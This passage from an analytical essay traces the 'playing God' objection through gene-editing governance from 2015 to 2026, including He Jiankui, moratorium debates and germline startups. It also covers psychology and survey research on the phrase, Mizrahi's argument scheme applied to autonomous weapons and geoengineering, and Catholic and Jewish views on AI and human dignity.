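The idea of heritage also has a political meaning. If the genome belongs to everyone, no couple, clinic or government may decide alone what to do with it. A critic can make this claim about authority without thinking that the genome is untouchable.

### The two conditions of 2015

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee and Paul Berg sat on it. Both men had helped draft the Asilomar statement forty years earlier. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee wrote that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in the clinic "unless and until" two conditions held:

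- "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved";
- "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The committee wanted regulatory oversight as well, and asked for a regular review of the question.

The statement does not use the phrase "playing God", but it includes the worries behind it. The committee listed inaccurate edits, unpredictable effects, and changes that would be difficult to remove from the population, along with inequality, coercion and the morality of "purposefully altering human evolution". Better experiments could settle whether the safety condition was met, but the consensus condition also gave a say to people who thought the practice wrong in itself, whose objections no experiment could meet. The committee took an international view for a reason close to UNESCO's, which was that the human genome "is shared among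 all nations", although each nation has the authority to regulate within its borders.

The committee did not define consensus or say who would have to agree, in how many countries, or who would declare that consensus had been reached. It asked the academies to create a permanent international forum that would include faith leaders, disabled people and the general public. Three years later, the organisers of the next summit were still calling for such a forum.

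Congress acted faster, and two weeks after the summit it passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2016, a spending law that included a rider on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves human trials of new treatments. Normally a company may begin a trial if the agency raises no objection within 30 days of receiving the application. The rider forbids the agency to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo, so the application is legally treated as never received and the trial cannot begin. Congress has renewed the rider every year since, mostly as one line among thousands in a bill it has to pass. The rider contains no finding about safety or morality.

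### The National Academies and the Nuffield Council, 2017 and 2018

The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), written by a committee of scientists, lawyers and ethicists, no longer made public consensus a condition for trials. It said trials needed caution, "but caution does not mean they must be prohibited". It would allow them only for couples with no reasonable alternative, against serious disease, and if the edit produced a version of the gene already common in healthy people. Doctors would have to plan to follow the families for generations, and the public would take part in continual reassessment.

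*Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, a critical article on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, called the committee's conclusion "a striking departure" from the prohibitions in dozens of countries. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of 61 statements by official and professional bodies, found that few bodies besides the committee gave even conditional support to germline editing.

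The committee took the playing-God objection to mean that humans lack the "god-like omniscience" they would need to change the genome safely. Like the 1982 commission, it replied that evolution has no such wisdom either. It described clinical trials as a way of responding to the limits of human knowledge. It also argued that there is no single natural genome to protect, because people carry Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA and every cell division introduces changes.

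This is the same interpretation as in 1982, and it answers the objection only if "playing God" means risking unforeseeable consequences. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* describes a religious version that this interpretation misses. Some critics grant that humans may acquire God's power to design children, but object that humans lack God's wisdom and love. A trial showing that an edit is accurate does not show whether parents and clinics will want the right edits. The article also offers a cleverer reply. If playing God means controlling a child's genes, then anyone who could edit and declines has also decided what those genes will be, so the objection applies to both choices. This reply works only if leaving something alone counts as controlling it, and people who think a decision belongs to God generally believe that not acting leaves it to God.

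By this time few scholars relied on the phrase "playing God." *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* cites a 2018 review of 180 articles that found 79 reasons against germline editing. Thirteen articles used the objection, and most of the concerns were about the child's safety.

Because future children cannot agree to an edit, the committee demanded fewer errors than in treatments for living patients. It did not treat the lack of consent as a veto, which is reasonable because no child consents to being conceived or to inheriting a disease. Follow-up would also be difficult, because a trial would need to study children and grandchildren who never joined it and whom nobody could compel to take part. The committee also considered a concern about justice, that separate choices by many parents could make society less accepting of disabled people, even without government coercion.

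The National Academies also noted that the FDA has no legal mandate to consider public views on whether a technology is intrinsically wrong. They said that discussion belonged in legislatures, in public meetings and at RAC, the NIH committee that had overseen gene splicing since the 1970s. In 2019 NIH ended RAC's review of gene therapy trials, renamed the committee and gave it a broader advisory role.

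In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, went further. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* quotes its conclusion that editing to influence future generations "could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances". Under the Council's two proposed principles, an edit must be consistent with the welfare of the person who will be born, and it must not be likely to increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. Neither principle separates treatment from enhancement, a distinction Michael Sandel's argument depended on. The Council had addressed the older objection in 2015, in a study of how people use the words "natural" and "unnatural", sometimes in a religious sense. It advised public bodies to avoid those words unless they explained the values behind them, which was kinder than the 2010 US commission's advice to stop saying "playing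 God".

The welfare principle seems to apply more clearly here than it did in the cloning debate, where the child owed its existence to the procedure. Editing alters an embryo that already exists, so a mistake makes that individual worse off. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has objected that clinics would in practice edit several embryos and choose one to implant, and so would decide which child is born as well as how healthy it is.

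### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, journalists learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had already produced gene-edited children. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) recounts his announcement that he had used CRISPR to make twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV. The fathers in the study had the virus and the mothers did not. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people of European descent lack a working copy of the gene and resist the most common strains of the virus.

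The experiment failed to give either girl the natural protective variant. Each had new mutations that nobody had studied, and one still had a normal copy of the gene. The data also suggested that edits differed between cells within the embryos. The girls had little to gain, because washing the father's sperm already prevents him from passing on the virus. The consent form described the work as a project to develop an AIDS vaccine.

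Since 2003, China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but the ban carried no serious penalty. The other safeguards depended on people telling the truth. Provincial investigators concluded that He Jiankui's team had forged the certificate of ethical review. They also found that the team had sent other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese fertility clinics may not treat men with HIV. He registered the trial publicly only after the twins were born. Several American scientists had heard of the plan, and some had argued against it, but they had no obvious authority to report it to. His team also published ethical principles for embryo editing, including respect for the child's autonomy and a rule against editing for vanity, in an article that was later retracted.

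In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for illegal medical practice. It also convicted two of his colleagues and confirmed the birth of a third edited child. China has since amended its criminal code to make implanting an edited embryo an offence in itself, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

The Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), citing an inadequate medical reason, a badly designed protocol, poor protection of the research subjects and secrecy. A better clinician could have avoided all of these faults, and the organisers did not cite the lack of societal consensus. They also wrote that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials.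 They no longer made societal agreement a condition, and wrote instead that public acceptance would probably vary from place to place and lead to different policies.

### The dispute over a moratorium

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Paul Berg, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 14 others called for a moratorium in the journal *Nature*. They wanted every country to forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years consulting other countries, explained its reasons and established that its own society broadly agreed. Research on embryos in the laboratory could continue. The proposal kept the 2015 requirement for consensus but made it workable by requiring agreement only within the country concerned and setting out a procedure. The head of NIH supported the proposal.

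Members of the 2015 committee disagreed about the call. Four signed it, none of whom had been on the Hong Kong committee. Doudna and Baltimore, who had served on both committees, opposed it. Doudna preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she took to mean an indefinite halt with no route to responsible use. That was inaccurate, since the proposal had a time limit and a published route, though bans do tend to outlast their terms. Baltimore thought fixed rules unwise while the science was moving so quickly.

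Others argued for going ahead in stages. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* cites two such plans from 2019, one from George Daley and Robin Lovell-Badge, also members of both committees, with Julie Steffann, and the other from the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu and Singer would begin with embryos that carry a disease fatal in early childhood, such as Tay-Sachs, because those embryos have the most to gain and the least to lose. Doctors would move to milder conditions only if the first children did well. Some families with inherited diseases also opposed a ban.

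A moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who was already breaking the rules, as opponents could point out. But a plain international prohibition would have given the people who knew about his plan less room for doubt and a clearer reason to report it.

A better objection to the staged plans is that their benefit would be small. Most couples at risk can already avoid passing on the disease by testing IVF embryos. Couples would need editing to have a healthy child related to both of them only in rare cases, such as when both have cystic fibrosis. Couples who can test their embryos would usually discard an affected one and choose another, so editing it would benefit the embryo but do little for the parents. The medical need is therefore smaller than one would expect from the number of people with genetic diseases.

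The critics who had opposed the 2017 report wanted more than a pause. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, published in 2020, argued that existing bans served to protect human rights and equality, safeguard children and prevent a new eugenics. More accurate editing would weaken only the reason about children. The statement blamed a "small but vocal group" of scientists and bioethicists for treating the question as settled.

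### The commission of 2020 and the WHO in 2021

After the Hong Kong summit, the American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission. Its report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. The first uses it proposed were even narrower than those proposed in 2017, and the parents would need to have no, or almost no, other way to have a healthy child related to both of them.

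The sponsors had asked the commission how to run a trial responsibly, not whether to run one, so the playing-God objection was outside its remit. The commission wanted each country to hold an extensive public debate before deciding whether to allow a trial. It also proposed an international panel to judge the science and a channel for reporting rogue experiments.

In July 2019 the WHO's director-general asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work until they had properly considered the implications. The WHO also had its own committee, whose reports of July 2021 gave governments a framework for oversight, with registers of trials, ways for whistleblowers to come forward, and rules on patients who travel abroad for treatment. The framework listed values, including caution, fairness, solidarity and the equal moral worth of all people, rather than relying on any one moral objection.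 The committee did not try to settle whether heritable editing should ever happen.

In March 2023 a third summit met in London. The organisers wrote, in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Their minimum conditions were reasonable safety and efficacy, legal authorisation, and rigorous oversight. They called public debate important but did not require consensus beyond that legal authorisation.

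### Companies and the ten-year halt

The next demand for a halt came in May 2025, when industry and two scientific societies proposed a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: scientists could not make the technique safe "for at least the next 10 years", there was no compelling medical need, and the world lacked the necessary regulation and ethical consensus. The groups also wanted stronger legal bans, and no funding or academic credit for researchers who worked on it without approval. The call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

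The companies behind the Alliance also had a commercial interest in a ban. They sell treatments that edit a patient's own body cells, and the signatories worried that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in the whole field. That interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but it helps explain why an industry asked for a ban on a related technology.

Start-ups were moving the other way. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought American policy might loosen because the Trump administration favored deregulation and supported IVF. That November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) responded to these commercial plans by repeating the call for a halt and rejecting the claim that the technology was ready. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that another company, Preventive, had raised $30 million and considered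 working in the United Arab Emirates.

A 2026 report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society says that two of the first companies, Cathy Tie's Manhattan company and Bootstrap Bio, shut down, citing money and internal conflict. Tie started again in March 2026 with Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States, on severe inherited diseases, under an independent ethics board. The Center's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use some treatments that the FDA has not approved, as a way around the federal prohibition. Those laws are meant for patients with serious illnesses and apply poorly to an unimplanted embryo.

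By 2026 researchers knew that Cas9's cuts could delete large stretches of DNA or whole pieces of chromosome, which made the original method a bad candidate for clinical use. Base editing instead nicks one strand of DNA and chemically changes a single letter of the code. In June 2026 teams at Columbia and Cambridge reported using it in human embryos that had no disease-causing mutation to correct. Kathy Niakan, who led the Cambridge study, said that base editing carries "a far lower risk" of chromosome errors. The Columbia scientists still called clinical use "premature". Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* that the study did not establish safety across the genome.

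If accuracy keeps improving, the fear that mistakes cannot be undone will matter more. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that new molecular methods could make edits reversible and so weaken the case for prohibition. Reversibility would answer the 2015 committee's worry about changes that are difficult to remove. It would not help a person whom the edit had harmed before birth, and someone in each generation would have to decide whether to keep the change.

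The moral questions the academies had set aside also returned. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* describes a May 2025 meeting in Boston run by the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a group of scholars that wants to widen the questions asked about biotechnology. In *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), the meeting's organisers asked the field to drop "a science-and-technology first approach". They proposed an international charter that would begin with human dignity and consider the limits of research.

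### Safety, consensus and the law

Every expert body kept safety as a condition, and all of them found that nobody had met it. This explains why no reputable clinic has tried. Even if Congress dropped its rider, the FDA would refuse a trial on the present evidence. But the safety condition restrains only people who accept the experts' judgment, and He Jiankui did not. The start-ups hope to meet it within a few years, but Smith and Hunt (2026) argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that medical need, ethics and governance would still be unsettled.

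No expert body ever explained how to recognise a consensus, and most stopped asking for one. The lack of consensus has still had a large effect, because most of the relevant laws already prohibit heritable editing. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 78 countries with a policy on the practice banned it, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Many of those laws are older than CRISPR and were written with dignity and eugenics in mind. A government that cannot agree to change such a law keeps it. In the American cloning debate, disagreement had the opposite effect because there was no federal ban to begin with.

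Stein reported in September 2026 that making gene-edited babies was still illegal in the United States, and the Cambridge team noted that British law did not permit it either. According to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were asking for enforceable international rules because clinics can move to avoid national bans.

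South Africa came closest to changing course. Many people read a section of its 2024 research ethics guidelines as opening the way to heritable editing. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and asked for wider consultation. No new safety finding prompted the withdrawal. A national dialogue began in Pretoria in October 2026.

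Britain and the United States had the same safety evidence on mitochondrial donation, but only Britain reached political agreement to allow it. The procedure replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. Mitochondria carry 37 genes of their own, so a daughter can pass the change on. British regulators consulted the public for several years, and Parliament legalised the procedure in 2015, while questions about its long-term effects were still open. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight babies born after it. The rider that Congress passed in December 2015 also covers this procedure, so no American clinic may offer it. Replacing genes that affect a cell's energy supply is a milder step than rewriting the rest of the genome, and it was easier for the British public to accept.

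## What people mean by the phrase, 2016 to 2020

The commissions of 1982, 1997 and 2010 asked theologians and philosophers what "playing God" meant. In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, the psychologists Waytz and Young (2019) ran what they believed were the first systematic experiments on the question. They started from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that "Do not play God" is a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides people's disapproval without much reasoning. Sunstein thought that what the rule covers varies between societies and over time.

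### Experiments on aversion to playing God

In the first study, 82 Americans rated how much each of 19 scientific procedures, including human cloning, involved playing God. Another 82 rated how morally acceptable the same procedures were. The more the first group thought a procedure involved playing God, the less acceptable the second group tended to find it, with a correlation of −0.50 (zero would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one).

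A second study asked 365 people both questions about four practices. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously, and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to global warming. Some of this may come from the wording, because the researchers gave participants a dictionary definition of playing God that included interfering in matters beyond the "(appropriate) sphere of human influence". Agreeing that vaccination fits that definition already implies some disapproval of it.

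Waytz and Young then wrote a seven-item scale to measure how averse a person is to playing God in general. It includes "playing God is morally wrong" and "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". Among 304 people, those with higher scores wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, which funds research. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with funding about 0.3 standard deviations lower. Higher scores did not predict lower funding for any other agency, and high scorers wanted to give more to defence and prisons.

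Two studies used real money. In one, 275 people could divide 30 cents between themselves, a stem cell charity and a charity that works against gun violence, and high scorers gave slightly less to stem cells. In the other, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which used genetically modified "golden rice". The researchers told them that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. High scorers still leaned towards the other charity, though the link was weak.

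The next two studies tested novelty. The researchers described an established medical practice with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On a seven-point scale, 494 people rated the new practice as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). A further study of 903 people repeated this and added a comparison with law, where the new practice was a way of sentencing drug offenders. People rated the new sentencing practice as no more like playing God than the old one, and as more acceptable. Waytz and Young inferred that people do not simply dislike change, and that novelty matters most in areas they think a non-human power governs. Another possible explanation is that people doubt any assurance about a new medical procedure, but worry less about a new sentencing rule because a legislature can reverse it.

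In the last study, 743 people first wrote about a time they had played God, a time someone they knew had done so, or a time they had cooked a meal. Those who had written about playing God then rated the 19 procedures about a quarter of a point more acceptable on the seven-point scale. Waytz and Young had dropped people who could not think of an example, which left 318 in the cooking group and just over 200 in each of the others. People who can easily recall playing God may be more relaxed about it, but the researchers checked and found that the imbalance did not explain the result.

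The examples people wrote are the best evidence of what they mean, and fewer than a quarter involved science. One person remembered deciding as a child which garden insects to kill, another cited giving birth, and a third thought that running a small business felt a bit like playing God. In a pilot study, people said that airline executives who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, and that the reverse was true of drivers who emit carbon monoxide. These answers suggest that many people use the phrase to mean holding too much power over others, which has little to do with genomes and is close to the hubris reading.

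### Religious belief

Waytz and Young concluded that aversion to playing God is distinct from religious belief. Two of their studies found no link between aversion and belief. In most of the others, aversion was still linked to disapproval of science after controlling for religiosity, belief in God and politics, though not in the golden rice study. When religion made a difference, believers usually judged more harshly. Their conclusion broadly fits the 2010 US commission's finding that secular critics of synthetic biology used the phrase more than religious groups did.

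The scale makes the conclusion less certain. Four of its seven items mention God by name. Atheists may disagree that God should make decisions about life and death only because they don't believe in God, and they would then score as comfortable with playing God. Waytz and Young suggested that atheists might express the same aversion as "Do not tamper with nature". All the participants were American, and the researchers left open whether the results hold for Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists.

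### What objectors told Pew

*Most Americans Accept Genetic Engineering of Animals That Benefits Human Health* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 2,537 adults about five uses of genetic engineering in animals. Pew asked some of those who thought a use took technology too far to give their main reason in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories.

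| Use | Adults who said "too far" | Objectors asked why | Cited nature or God's plan | Cited God's plan | Most common other theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes that spread less disease | 29% | 181 | 29% | 8% | Harm to ecosystems (24%) |
| Animals that grow organs for transplant | 41% | 293 | 18% | 11% | Animal suffering (21%) |
| More nutritious meat | 55% | 457 | 19% | 9% | Unknown long-term effects (20%) |
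| Bringing back an extinct species | 67% | 560 | 23% | 12% | Ecosystems, or "extinct for a reason" (28%) |
| Aquarium fish that glow | 77% | 764 | 18% | 8% | No need, or a waste (48%) |

Objections about nature and God's plan, counted together, were the most common theme only for mosquitoes, and their lead over ecosystem worries was too small to mean much in a sample of 181. People who gave this reason made up roughly 7 percent of all adults for organs and 15 percent for extinct species. The share who cited God's plan specifically was much smaller.

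More people opposed uses that offered less benefit to humans. Someone who thought it was always wrong to alter an animal's genome would object to the mosquito as much as to the glowing fish, so most people were probably judging the purpose. One objector to the fish called it "playing God to entertain rather [than] help us". Among the most religious, 48 percent accepted growing organs in animals, compared with 68 percent of the least religious, but the two groups accepted the mosquitoes at almost the same rate, 69 and 71 percent.

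### Later surveys, including two on AI

Solomon, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Which religious and personal characteristics predict attitudes toward gene editing?*, asked 4,939 American adults to rate statements including "I think gene editing is wrong because it is like playing God". They averaged these ratings with those for four other worries, such as side effects and changes to eye color, so their results show who is concerned about gene editing in general. On a seven-point scale, Muslims averaged 4.97 and atheists 3.95, with the other groups in between. Concern varied more within groups than between them. Distrust of the healthcare system predicted concern better than any religious belief, and people who knew more genetics supported gene editing less. If the playing-God objection often expresses distrust of the people in charge, more information about the science won't remove it.

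*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys on AI. Among 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious saw it as a greater threat, and the researchers tested aversion to playing God as one possible explanation. They concluded that attitudes to interfering with nature and social identity may both help shape the link.

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found what looks like the opposite. In two surveys of 695 Americans in total, more religious people asked AI chatbots for moral advice more often. This seemed to be mainly because they seek moral advice more often from all sources, including non-religious ones. Young worked on both these surveys and the 2019 experiments, but the surveys did not measure aversion to playing God. The two findings are compatible, since a person can fear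 what AI will do to society and still ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with a sister.

Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did not oppose using AI. Of those who did, most said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Someone with an intrinsic objection would answer this way, but people also often do so when a survey asks them to imagine being wrong.

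### What the studies cannot show

None of this settles whether the playing-God objection is a good one, because cloning might be permissible or wrong however many people think it is playing God. Waytz and Young end by recommending research into how to "mollify" negative attitudes so that science can advance. This assumes that the attitudes are an obstacle rather than a warning, which their data do not support. A donor who passes over golden rice after hearing that it works better may be mistaken about vitamin A, or may be acting on a conviction that some methods are wrong even when they work, and the donation would look the same either way.

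The writing experiment comes closest to addressing whether the objection is sound, because it changed people's judgments without telling them anything new about the 19 procedures. This suggests that the judgments depend partly on what is familiar. But remembering an earlier case can also be a good reason to change one's judgment. Someone who recalls that people once condemned vaccination in the same words, and that it turned out well, has some evidence of how reliable the charge is.

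### Weckert and Mizrahi

Philosophers were also arguing over whether the phrase is useful. In a 2016 chapter, *Playing God: What Is the Problem?*, John Weckert took it to mean extending human control so far that people lack the knowledge or capacity to make competent decisions about what they now control. He argued that whether an act is wrong then depends on its consequences, which cost-benefit analysis, the precautionary principle and other methods of assessing risk already address. He therefore called the phrase "redundant and perhaps just a rhetorical device", though only from a secular point of view. The 1982 commission had also reduced the objection to a concern about consequences, but it kept the phrase.

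Moti Mizrahi, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* (2020), quotes Weckert and answers him. Mizrahi wanted a version of the argument that atheists could use, so he relied on the concept of God and not on God's existence. In the traditional concept, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a being would never lose control of a technology, fail to foresee its effects or misuse it. Humans play God when they pretend that the same is true of them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

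1. We should not, morally speaking, play God.
2. Using a new technology, T, amounts to playing God.
3. So we should not, morally speaking, use T.

Whether the second premise is true depends on three critical questions:

- Could T get out of the control of human beings, who are not all-powerful?
- Could T have consequences that human beings, who are not all-knowing, do not foresee?
- Could human beings, who are not perfectly good, misuse or abuse T?

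The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument. It is never conclusive, because other evidence can outweigh it.

### Autonomous weapons

Mizrahi's main example outside biology is lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. He sets out the argument against them and leaves the reader to answer the questions.

On control, Mizrahi cites UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned in 2019 of machines with the "power and discretion to select targets and take lives without human involvement". Such a weapon might keep attacking after its operators wanted it to stop. Mizrahi gives no example of an unforeseen consequence, but one possibility is that two armies' weapons react to each other faster than any officer can follow. On misuse, he points out that someone could hack the weapons. He rightly treats this as a separate danger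 from a weapon going rogue, because a weapon that reliably follows orders could still follow a hacker's.

Answering yes to all three questions gives Mizrahi a strong argument against using the weapons. Under the same scheme, if the only problem were loss of control, engineers should work on safety, and if the only problem were abuse, legislators should write rules against it. Mizrahi is more lenient about genetic engineering, calling for a moratorium until people better understand how it could go wrong. The conclusion about weapons has no such condition, and the three questions don't explain the difference.

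### Whether "could" is enough

The word "could" makes the test too easy to fail. Nitrogen fertiliser washes off fields into rivers, where it unintentionally feeds algae, and terrorists have made bombs from it. The answer to all three questions is yes, so by this test farmers who use it are playing God. Dreiman and Green, who applied Mizrahi's questions to climate engineering in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, concede that many technologies, if not all, would produce the same answers.

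In their own case, whether the intervention could get out of control depends on how much it cools the planet. They considered a plan to halve the rate of global warming over 15 years by using aircraft to release sulphur high in the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, the warming that the sulphur had masked could return quickly, an effect called termination shock. But they cite researchers who think that a programme that cooled the planet by only a few tenths of a degree could stop suddenly without that effect.

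A usable version would cover how likely each failure is, how bad it would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what would happen if people did nothing. Mizrahi follows common usage in treating only action as playing God, so his questions omit the people who catch a disease because nobody released the modified mosquitoes.

With these additions, however, the scheme looks like ordinary risk assessment, as Weckert said. Mizrahi replies that his scheme concerns what people morally ought to do, while an argument from bad consequences concerns how to reach one's goals. This is unconvincing, because harm to other people is a moral reason against an action whatever one's goals are. He also replies that the scheme depends on the concept of God, since its questions come from God's attributes and not from a claim about causes. The attributes do explain why there are three questions, but each question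 is about what a technology might cause, and only evidence about causes can answer it.

Mizrahi's scheme can still be useful as a checklist. Dreiman and Green checked specific proposals for governing climate engineering against the three questions and found that most dealt with control and some with knowledge, but few aimed to ensure that people would use the technology for good. A conventional risk assessment could have revealed this gap, but apparently none had.

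A better defence of the scheme takes the word "pretend" seriously. Mizrahi thinks that anyone who uses a technology that could go wrong is pretending that it could not, but an anaesthetist who monitors the patient's breathing throughout an operation is admitting that the drug could kill. People pretend to be gods when they act as if nothing could go wrong, by skipping the tests, leaving out the off switch or refusing outside inspection. This version of the charge is about conduct, so a risk assessment that only estimates the chance of harm would miss it. It comes close to the test for hubris that Allen Buchanan suggested in his testimony on synthetic biology.

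### What the scheme leaves out

Mizrahi intended his account as advice on how people should use the phrase, but he also thought it captured what worries them. He interpreted two responses from the Pew survey as fears that genetic engineering could go seriously wrong. One respondent had written that "we have no right to bring animals back and play God". That is a claim about authority, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the revived animals do harm. The other complained that the glowing fish were only entertainment. Of the objectors to the fish, 5 percent mentioned unintended consequences in general and 2 percent mentioned ecosystems.

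Mizrahi's definition fits the sacredness reading least well. Suppose that cloning a child became perfectly safe, its effects fully known and its abuse impossible. The answers to Mizrahi's three questions would then all be no, and by his definition the parents would not be playing God. The Vatican, whose objection to cloning did not depend on harm, would say that they still were. His definition leaves out the Vatican's position without refuting it.

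*Playing God: Symbolic Arguments Against Technology* (Simons 2022) discusses the accusation, alongside Sandel's argument about giftedness, as a challenge to what a technology means for people's values, not to its effects on health or wellbeing. Mizrahi could accommodate such critics by adding a fourth question: would using the technology be wrong even for people with perfect control, foresight and goodwill? Engineers and risk assessors could not answer it. An objector who says yes would have to explain why, as the 1982 commission asked its theologians to do, and anyone who says no would have to respond to that explanation instead of offering another safety study.

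## Sacredness and human dignity as objections to AI, 2020 to 2026

On the sacredness reading, the "playing God" objection applies to AI only if AI violates something sacred. Training a model does not alter a genome or human reproduction, so critics point to other violations. Some think only God or nature should make a mind. Others think AI degrades people by imitating or replacing them, and still others think people have begun to treat AI as a god.

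The Catholic Church has written about all three complaints at length in two texts, neither of which rejects AI as such. In January 2025, with Pope Francis's approval, two Vatican offices issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note comparing AI with human intelligence. His successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour.

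### Making a mind

*Antiqua et Nova* describes science and technology as ways people work with God to improve the created world, and technological progress as part of God's plan. It gives no support to the idea that building AI trespasses on God's work.

The Vatican also denies that anybody has made a mind. It holds that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, body and soul, while a machine's "intelligence" is only its ability to produce suitable outputs. A footnote adds that even a future AI that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". The note describes most AI as narrow tools for single tasks, which is out of date for frontier AI. But no new model could refute the footnote, because it is a claim about what a mind is, not a forecast of what machines will do.

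Other Catholics have reached the same view about the phrase. Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality* begins with a friend's remark that AI developers were "playing God", at which everyone present nodded. The essayist notes that almost nobody says this about vaccines or sewers. He would call most technology "playing humanity", and thinks the fault lies in how people relate to a technology, not in making it.

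An older Jewish treatment of the same act appears in the Talmud, where Rava, a Babylonian sage, creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the creature, gets no answer and tells it to return to its dust. The passage does not blame Rava, who teaches just before the story that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that such a creature could not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, reasoning that Zeira would not have destroyed it if it could. These rabbis were more concerned with the standing of such a being than with whether a person may make one. Zeira judged the creature by whether it could speak, a test that a chatbot would pass easily.

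Parents also make minds, so the objection must be to how a mind is made. In the cloning debate, Leon Kass and several theologians argued that a maker stands above what he makes, and this fits AI better than it fitted cloning. A company designs its model, owns it, rents it out and can delete it. But this is wrong only if the model is someone. Otherwise, owning it is no worse than owning any other machine. The objection to making minds therefore holds only if AI has a mind, while the Vatican's objection about dignity holds only if it doesn't, so a critic cannot consistently raise both against the same system.

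### Imitating and replacing people

For the Vatican, a person's worth comes from being created in God's image and does not depend on skills or achievements. An unborn child or an unconscious patient has it in full. The danger the Vatican sees in treating AI and human intelligence as equivalents is that people will start to value one another by the work they can do. It approves some uses of AI and rejects others in the same field:

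| Field | Uses the Vatican welcomes | Uses it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Help with diagnosis, wider access to care | AI deciding on treatment, or replacing the relationship between patient and doctor |
| Education | Tailored help and quick feedback, alongside a teacher | Extensive reliance that leaves students less able to work on their own |
| Work | Taking over mundane tasks, assisting human judgment | Replacing workers for the sake of efficiency |
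| War | Analysis that helps nations keep the peace | Weapons that find and strike targets without human intervention |
| Relationships | Helping people connect with each other | Passing AI off as a person |

Two of these limits are absolute. Treatment decisions should "never be delegated to AI", and the note repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. The Vatican also argues from consequences, for example that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war. But its main objection is intrinsic, because a machine has no moral judgment and making a weapon more accurate would not change that. This differs from the earlier objection that people were taking decisions that belong to God, since the Vatican objects to people handing their own decisions to machines.

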